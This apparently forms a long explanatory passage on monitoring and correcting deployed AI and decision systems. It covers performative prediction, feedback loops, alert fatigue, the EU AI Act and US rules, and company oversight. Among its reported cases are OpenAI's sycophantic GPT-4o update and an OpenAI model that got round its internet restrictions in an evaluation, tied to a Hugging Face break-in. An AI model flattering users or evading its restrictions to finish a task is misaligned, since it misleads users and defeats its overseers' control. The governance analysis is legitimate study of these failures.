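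*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can also remain accurate after deployment while the decisions based on it do harm. Suppose the fraud screen treats new accounts as suspicious, and slow reviews drive honest new customers away. Fraudsters then make up a larger share of the remaining new accounts, so a larger share of the flags is correct and the screen looks better.

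### Performative prediction

The general name for this problem is performative prediction, in which acting on a prediction changes the outcomes it is supposed to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a borrower a high interest rate because it considers them risky, which makes them more likely to default.

Organisations often respond to changing data by retraining the model on the latest cases. But the new model changes people's behaviour again, so the organisation may have to keep retraining. The process settles only if it reaches a stable point, where retraining on the data that a model has produced gives back the same model. Let θ stand for a model's settings, *D*(θ) for the data that appear once the organisation uses those settings, and ℓ(*z*; θ) for the loss, or size of the error, on a case *z*. The settings θ*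 are stable if

θ* = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over cases *z* from *D*(θ*)

The settings θ* appear on both sides because the model has to be the best one for the data that it causes.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how far the data can move when the settings change by one unit. The loss must curve upwards by at least γ everywhere, so that each round of retraining has one clear best answer. β limits how sharply the slope of the loss can change when the settings or the data change. Retraining therefore settles if people react only weakly to changes in the model and the loss meets these two conditions. The researchers also show that if any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

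When the condition holds, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is 0.5, seven rounds are enough to remove 99% of the original distance. If it is 0.9, this can take 44 rounds, or nearly four years of monthly retraining. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) finds that εβ/γ also determines whether an organisation can give reliable margins of error for its predictions once the system has settled.

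Perdomo and colleagues give a simple example in which forecasts never settle. Adapted to refunds, the example has the retailer forecast fraud each month on a scale from 0 to 1. If the forecast is at least 0.5, staff check everything and fraudsters stay away, so the outcome is 0. If the forecast is lower, staff relax and the fraudsters return, so the outcome is 1. A retailer that uses the previous month's outcome as its next forecast will predict 1, 0, 1, 0 forever, and every forecast will be wrong.

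Real guardrails often use cut-offs, which can make outcomes jump. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites data from Wisconsin public schools, which gave extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating fell below a cut-off. Actual graduation rates jumped at that line, so a tiny change in a prediction could greatly change a student's prospects. The 2020 result doesn't cover such jumps, and a single stable model may not exist when they occur. Even without jumps, strong reactions to a model's predictions can make a stable model extremely hard to compute.

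Farina and Perdomo prove that an organisation can get round this by switching at random among several models. The models must come from a "no-regret" learning method, meaning one whose average loss eventually comes close to that of the best fixed model in hindsight. The random mixture is then close to stable, however people react to it. In the fraud example, one such method forecasts the average of all past months instead of repeating the latest one. The forecasts then settle near 0.5, even though the outcome still varies between 0 and 1.

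A stable model can still give bad results. A retailer's model could refuse many honest customers and remain stable because no retrained model fits the remaining data better. The model that performs best after people have reacted to it may be different, and Perdomo and colleagues show that the two are guaranteed to be close only under further conditions. They also assume that using the same model twice produces the same data, which is doubtful when fraudsters remember what worked last time. Farina and Perdomo extend the earlier result to data that depend on all the models used so far.

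### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. Participants in NIST's workshops named it a major challenge for monitoring, according to Rao and colleagues. Suppose appeals usually rise and fall with wrongful refusals, so the retailer rewards its refunds team for reducing appeals. The team could make fewer mistakes, or it could move the appeal form to a page that few customers find. Appeals would fall either way, so they would no longer be a good measure of wrongful refusals.

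Complaints can distort policy even if nobody manipulates the figures. In the earlier example, 600 of the month's 1,000 errors are wrongful payments, which nobody reports, and 400 are wrongful refusals, a quarter of which lead to complaints. Suppose the retailer loosens its rules, halving wrongful refusals to 200 but raising wrongful payments to 900. Complaints fall from 100 to 50 while total errors rise to 1,100. As Rao and colleagues note, some customers also stay silent because complaining is too much trouble or they don't know they can. A fall in complaints from one group may therefore be a poor measure of how the retailer treats that group.

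### ChatGPT's flattering update

An April 2025 update to ChatGPT is a well-documented example of user approval misleading an AI company. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

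During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that is right. OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse.

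Before launching the update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations, including tests of behaviour, and the model generally did well. A small number of users then tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions, and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy directly.

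The company went with the encouraging numbers despite the experts' unease and launched the update, which it later called "the wrong call". The A/B test was a poor check on the training because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users reward flattery in training, they will probably also reward it in the test. The expert testers' impressions were vague, but they came from a different source, so they deserved more weight than their small number might suggest.

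OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, early use and feedback had shown that the model was not behaving as the company wanted. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid new problems.

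The company then changed its rules for releasing models:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can now block a launch, as safety risks already could.
- OpenAI committed to blocking a launch on the strength of expert judgment or indirect measurements, even if the A/B test looks good.
- It began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process and planned broader tests of behaviour.
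- Some updates would first go to volunteers who wanted to give feedback.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The second change matters most, because a new test for sycophancy would not catch the next unexpected fault. The change also gives experts considerable power to delay a product on grounds that are hard to check. OpenAI described its explanation of the sycophancy as an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the new reward signal. The ratings probably contributed, but readers can't tell how much.

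### Correcting too much, too late

OpenAI could see the problem within days. The retailer often waits weeks for warehouse inspections, and Manapat recommends allowing 60 days for cardholders to dispute fraudulent payments. Staff who react strongly to old data can keep overshooting the right setting.

Suppose the fraud screen's threshold is one step too strict. Each month, staff adjust it according to the error they measured for the previous month:

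*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) − *g* · *x*(*t* − 1)

Here *x*(*t*) is the error in month *t*, with positive numbers meaning too strict and negative numbers too lenient. The number *g* is the share of the measured error that staff correct at once.

| Month | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full correction, *g* = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Quarter correction, *g* = 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

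With full corrections, the threshold is right in month 2. But staff are still looking at data from month 1, when it was too strict, so they loosen it again. By month 3 it is too lenient, and the cycle repeats every six months without settling. Honest customers complain in one season and fraud losses rise in another, and each time staff have a reasonable explanation for the change. If staff instead make only a quarter of each correction, the error shrinks steadily.

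In this model, any *g* between 0 and 1 eventually works, but a value above 1/4 causes some overshooting. A longer delay requires smaller corrections. If the data arrive another month later, full corrections make the swings grow, and they fade only if *g* is below about 0.62. The retailer could also make a full correction and then wait for data from the new setting before changing it again.

Measurements contain random error, so staff who correct every small difference will partly be reacting to that error. But small adjustments are a bad response to an emergency, such as a leak of payment details.

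### Tired reviewers and trusted advice

Many of the retailer's safeguards depend on people who examine flags and correct mistakes. Under Setting A, 85% of the flags these reviewers receive are wrong, so they may start dismissing flags out of habit. This is called alarm fatigue, and hospitals have studied it for years.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed how 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York responded to about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug alerts. They typically accepted about 19% of the reminders and fewer than 1% of the drug alerts. The likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder per visit, and by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient.

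The total number of patients or visits made no clear difference, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over the following months. This suggests that clinicians were coping with too many uninformative alerts at once, and weren't simply growing used to them. The study didn't assign alerts randomly, so other differences between clinicians may explain part of the result. Still, removing repeats would be an easy first step for the retailer. If a reviewer has already cleared a customer's photograph, the screen shouldn't flag it again when the customer writes to ask about the payment.

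Anthropic found a decline over a much shorter period. It hired 1,053 professional testers to use Claude Code, which asked them to approve commands before running them. Once in each session, the company replaced a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after at least 50 requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

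The company used the study to justify making the automated check its default, and the testers had less to lose than ordinary users because they were not working on their own projects. But the company's records of real use also suggest that people examine some requests more closely than others. Users approved 97% of requests to run individual commands but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed. Many of the commands were harmless, so a high approval rate is unsurprising, but the contrast is still another reason to keep the number of approval points small.

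People can also trust a system's advice too much, even when they are paying attention. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

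| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group of radiologists got fewer than half of the cases right when the advice was wrong. The researchers invented the advice and made it wrong far more often than a hospital would probably accept, so the figures don't show how often radiologists make such mistakes at work.

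Over-reliance on the assistant can distort the retailer's evidence as well as its decisions. Suppose staff review 10,000 of the assistant's proposals and 100 are wrong. If the reviewers notice only a fifth of the mistakes, they override 20 proposals. A manager who treats overrides as a count of errors will put the error rate at 0.2% instead of 1%, and may stop requiring human approval too soon. The retailer could plant some wrong proposals, which would reveal how many the reviewers miss.

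Organisations can also get used to breaking their own rules. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* cites a study of two large medical centres in which doctors overrode 83.3% of drug-allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013. Many overrides are medically justified, so the rise doesn't prove that care became worse, but it makes unjustified overrides harder to notice.

Users of Claude Code loosened their own controls much faster. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of its command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and the share was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. Each rule probably saved its author a tedious interruption, and most of the commands it allowed would have been harmless.

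The retailer could drift in the same way if it judged each month against the one before. A monthly rise of 0.1 percentage points in the assistant's error rate would seem too small to discuss, but eleven such rises would take the rate from 1% to 2.1%, past its limit. Staff should therefore keep comparing results with the original baseline.

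## Who is responsible and what the law requires

Comparing each month with the original baseline works only if somebody has that job and can report a bad result without suffering for it. The refunds manager is a poor choice, because a rise in errors makes the refunds team look bad. The retailer could divide the work like this:

| Task | Who does it | What that person may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Own the policy: write the rules, propose changes and answer for the results | Refunds manager | Approve changes to the rules |
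| Measure: choose the audit sample, count the errors and report them | Analyst in the finance department | Propose changes, or move a passing score after seeing the results |
| Stop the assistant | Anyone on duty | Restart it after a full stop |
| Approve changes | Head of payments, advised by the fraud team | Produce the measurements behind the decision |
| Check that the others did their jobs | Internal auditor, or an outsider once a year | Do any of the other jobs |

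Measuring and approving are separate jobs mainly because results often need interpretation. In the replay test of the $300 limit, 180 of the 480 disputed claims had no clear answer. The retailer left them out and calculated a gain of about $1,500 a month. Counting half of them as wrongful payments would have turned that gain into a loss of about $375 a month. Both methods are defensible, so someone who wants the lighter workload shouldn't make the choice.

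The drawback of this separation is that an analyst in finance may not recognise a faked tear and will need the fraud team's help, and each handover takes time.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which developers sign voluntarily, divides the work in a similar way. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), signatories must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and assurance (checking that the rest works). They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The retailer's analyst would need similar support, including access to the logs to count errors.

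A shop with four employees can't fill five roles, but it can write down the passing score before anyone runs a test and pay an outsider to recheck some of its audited cases. Suppose a bookkeeper charges $150 to recheck 50 cases chosen at random from the shop's own audits. The recheck would almost certainly find at least one error if the shop had mislabelled 10% of its cases, and would have a 64% chance of finding one if it had mislabelled 2%.

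An outsider should be able to pick any refund and trace it to the version of the rules in force, the person who approved that version and the evidence they had. The outsider should also be able to recalculate the reported error rate. This requires the list of audited cases, an account of how they were chosen, and the auditors' labels, with timestamps showing whether the auditors labelled each case before seeing the assistant's answer.

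Organisations easily lose the records of failed tests, rejected proposals and dismissed alarms. Without them, an outsider who sees one successful test can't tell whether it was the first attempt or the tenth. If a bad version has a 5% chance of passing each test, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts.

### The EU AI Act's loop

The AI Act requires a version of the slow loop for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as employment, education and law enforcement, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Refunds for shoppers aren't on the list, so the assistant probably falls outside these duties, although the retailer must tell customers that they are dealing with AI. When it proposed the Act, the European Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements under it.

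If the retailer also buys software that ranks job applicants, that software would normally count as high-risk. The Act calls the software's developer the "provider". A company that builds such a system for its own use is both provider and deployer.

**Risk management.** Before selling the software, the provider must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, take measures against them, and test the software against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. The provider might, for instance, set a maximum gap between the rates at which the software wrongly rejects men and women. The European Commission's *Article 9*, which sets out this duty, describes a continuous process that is regularly reviewed and updated and includes evaluating risks that emerge from monitoring.

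The Act's requirement to adopt measures covers the risks identified in the first step but doesn't mention those that monitoring reveals later, which leaves a small gap. Once monitoring reveals a risk, though, that risk is known and should be included when the first step is repeated.

As the deployer, the retailer must follow the provider's instructions, have competent people with real authority oversee the software, and monitor it in use. If the retailer has reason to think the software presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the provider and the national authority and suspend use. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires it to keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. That would be long enough to investigate a problem like the false tip in Philadelphia.

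**Monitoring by the provider.** *Article 72* of the EU AI Act requires the provider to gather and analyse performance data throughout the software's lifetime, under a written plan, and to check that the software still meets the Act's requirements. The provider can collect this evidence from all its customers. A retailer with 200 applicants a year learns little about unequal treatment from its own figures, but a provider with 500 such customers has 100,000 cases a year.

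Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, the provider must report an incident to the national authority once it has established a likely link between the incident and its system, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete.

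The provider then has to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. During the investigation, it must not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause before telling the authorities. A provider that needs to patch its software quickly should therefore keep a working copy of the faulty version.

All these deadlines start from the day somebody becomes aware of the incident, so a company that monitors less carefully can report later without missing one. The duty to collect data actively is the main protection against this.

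### When these duties apply

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including Articles 9 and 26. It entered into force on 27 July 2026. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027 for products under Annex I. The preamble cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons.

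The amendment also drops the proposed binding template for post-market monitoring. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, points out that providers still need a monitoring plan. They will have more freedom to fit the plan to their business, but authorities may find the plans harder to compare. The guidance may arrive only three months before the first deadline.

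Summaries differ on when Articles 72 and 73 apply. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the privacy think tank FPF, describes the obligations for high-risk systems as postponed but does not address these two articles separately. The Future of Life Institute lists Article 73 as applying from 2 August 2026.

Articles 72 and 73 of the AI Act have formally applied since 2 August 2026. Article 113, reproduced as amended in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, applies the Act from that date except for listed parts. It postpones Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, but the list doesn't include Chapter IX, which contains Articles 72 and 73.

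The monitoring and reporting duties probably bind almost nobody yet. Article 6, which defines high-risk systems, is almost entirely in the postponed part. Article 111, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also exempts high-risk systems that reached the market before the postponed rules start, unless their design changes significantly after that date. Those rules start in December 2027, so job-ranking software already on sale is exempt for now. Article 72 would also make little sense alone, since it requires providers to check compliance with rules that don't apply yet. This is an interpretation, though, and a cautious provider might start monitoring and reporting anyway.

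The drafting creates an odd mismatch in timing for regulated products. The tracker Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats Articles 72 and 73 as brought forward for many of these products, even though the requirements those articles support were delayed by a year.

The exemption for older systems could discourage improvement. A provider can keep selling the same design after the deadline without meeting the new requirements, but must meet all of them if it changes the design significantly. If monitoring showed that the software ranked women too low, and fixing this required a redesign, the provider would have a financial reason to leave the fault alone. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

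The amendment also changes who receives some reports. If the same company or group of companies provides both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system built on it, reports of serious incidents generally go to the EU's AI Office, which informs the national authority. Other reports go directly to national authorities, some of which are barely set up. FPF named only five countries that had notified the Commission of their contact points by the summer of 2026, and three more whose decisions weren't final.

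### Rules in the United States and ISO/IEC 42001

Federal agencies in the United States follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. Its strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies have to test these systems before use, assess their impact, get a review from someone in the agency who didn't help develop them, and monitor them once they are in use. An agency has to stop using a system that doesn't meet these minimum practices, unless its chief AI officer grants a written waiver. An agency that finds a fault therefore has to act on the system, but has more choice about whether to rewrite its own policy.

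The bank regulators' April 2026 guidance also covers monitoring and repair, but supervisory guidance in the United States doesn't have the force of law.

ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, but a customer may demand a certificate. An organisation that adopts the standard must monitor its AI management system, audit it internally and have senior managers review it at planned intervals. When something fails to meet the requirements, the organisation must correct it, consider whether to remove the cause, check that the correction worked and change the management system if necessary. The management review gives the organisation a regular occasion for what Argyris calls double-loop learning, although managers can hold the meeting without questioning anything.

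| Rules | Is monitoring required? | Must findings lead to change? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Yes, by provider and deployer | Yes: suspend use, correct the system and update risk management |
| M-25-21, for high-impact federal AI | Yes | Yes for the system, which the agency must fix or stop using, unless it has a waiver |
| US bank guidance of 2026 | Expected, without legal force | Expected for persistently poor models |
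| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes, for organisations that adopt it | Yes, including changes to the management system where necessary |

These rules mostly let the organisation choose its own limits. A retailer that tolerated a 5% error rate could earn the same ISO certificate as one that tolerated 2%, if both managed their systems as the standard requires.

### How often companies review their own rules

Developers of the most capable models set out many of their limits in published frameworks, such as the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published in May 2026. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers, including OpenAI, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it at least once a year. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and the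 reasons for the change within 30 days.

A yearly review alone is slow for this technology, because a fault that appears at a random point in the year will go unreviewed for six months on average. OpenAI acted sooner after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, announcing in August that it would revise its Preparedness Framework. Organisations need reviews triggered by events, such as a serious incident or a new ability in the model, as well as a yearly review to catch problems that don't trigger one.

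The California law lets the company choose most of its own rules, then imposes penalties of up to $1 million per violation for breaking them. This makes published promises more credible, but it also encourages companies to make vague ones, because a promise of "appropriate" monitoring is much easier to keep than a promise to monitor every run in which a model uses tools.

### Should companies check themselves?

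Companies can act faster than authorities. OpenAI's Control Room can halt a model's output within 35 seconds, whereas a national authority has seven days to act after receiving a report under Article 73 of the AI Act. Changing the law takes longer. The amendment of the AI Act, which FPF calls swift, took eight months from proposal to publication. The Commission's guidance on reporting serious incidents was due in August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September, but the final version had not appeared when FPF wrote its summary in the summer of 2026.

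Companies also know their systems better than regulators do. A regulator would struggle to choose the right fraud threshold for one retailer, let alone for thousands, and a threshold fixed in law would soon be out of date.

But companies have a stake in what they find. Before OpenAI restored access to its long-running model, it judged for itself how severe the actions missed by its new monitor were. Anthropic confirmed a second failure of the filters on its contractor platforms only after an outside tip. Waymo's own fix for closed lanes had already failed when the California regulator imposed its ban.

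The public may also never learn of failures that leave no outside victim. Hugging Face could itself have reported the July break-in, but few outsiders could have known about the OpenAI model that got round its internet restrictions in September. Reporting duties are meant to fill this gap but may do so only partly. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

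Outside checks can fail too, as New York City's law on automated hiring tools shows. Since 2023 the city has required employers that use such tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tools. The New York State Comptroller later audited the city's enforcement. City officials had found one apparent violation among 32 companies, but the state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

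Federal agencies have also had trouble keeping the most basic records of their AI uses, and they can't monitor a system that is missing from those records. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on 20 agencies with current or planned uses of AI. Only five had given complete information about each use. Practice may have improved since then, because the report predates M-25-21.

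The case for company discretion is strongest for urgent decisions, such as blocking a payment or pausing a model. There is usually time to involve an outsider when a company counts its own failures or loosens a rule, which is when its conflict of interest matters most. The retailer could keep full control of daily operations and have an outsider relabel 100 of its 1,000 monthly audits, which would cost about $300 at the usual rate. The stakes are much higher for a frontier developer, so outsiders should also receive incident reports by a fixed deadline and have the power to order a stop.

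For systems that the AI Office supervises, the amended AI Act lets a company under investigation propose its own commitments, drawing on its knowledge of the system. The AI Office can then make those commitments binding and fine the company for breaking them.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Courts provide another outside check, though usually after the damage is done. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The state claims that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The case is only weeks old, and its allegations are untested.

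If the case turns on negligence, the court will have to decide what precautions a reasonable developer would have taken. A well-known American test, from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in a 1947 case about a runaway barge, treats the lack of a precaution as negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose the retailer could prevent its assistant from emailing payment details to outside addresses for $5,000, and that without this control there is a 1% chance of a leak that would cost customers $2 million. The expected loss is $20,000, so a retailer that skipped the control would probably look negligent. Courts don't apply the formula mechanically, but it shows which facts matter.

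OpenAI's burden is the easiest part to estimate because the company has disclosed how much computing power its added monitoring uses. The amount is large but evidently manageable. Nobody had measured the probability beforehand, so the argument may largely be about what OpenAI could have foreseen.

OpenAI's publications help the state here. In August the company acknowledged gaps in its monitoring. Its account of the long-running model also suggests that it knew before the break-in that a model might work around restrictions to finish a task. OpenAI could reply that the long-running model was a different model in a different setting, and that it had isolated the evaluation. That reply is less convincing because the evaluation was testing the models' ability to attack computer systems, and an escape is one of the most obvious ways for such a test to go wrong.

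A victory for the state would give other developers a strong reason to monitor internal tests as closely as public products. It could also make them less open. Much of what outsiders know about these failures comes from accounts OpenAI chose to publish, and its lawyers may advise against publishing the next one. Mandatory reporting would reduce this problem, because a company couldn't lower its legal risk by staying silent. Lawmakers could also limit how far plaintiffs may use a report as evidence if the company filed it promptly and in full, though victims might then find it harder to prove their case.
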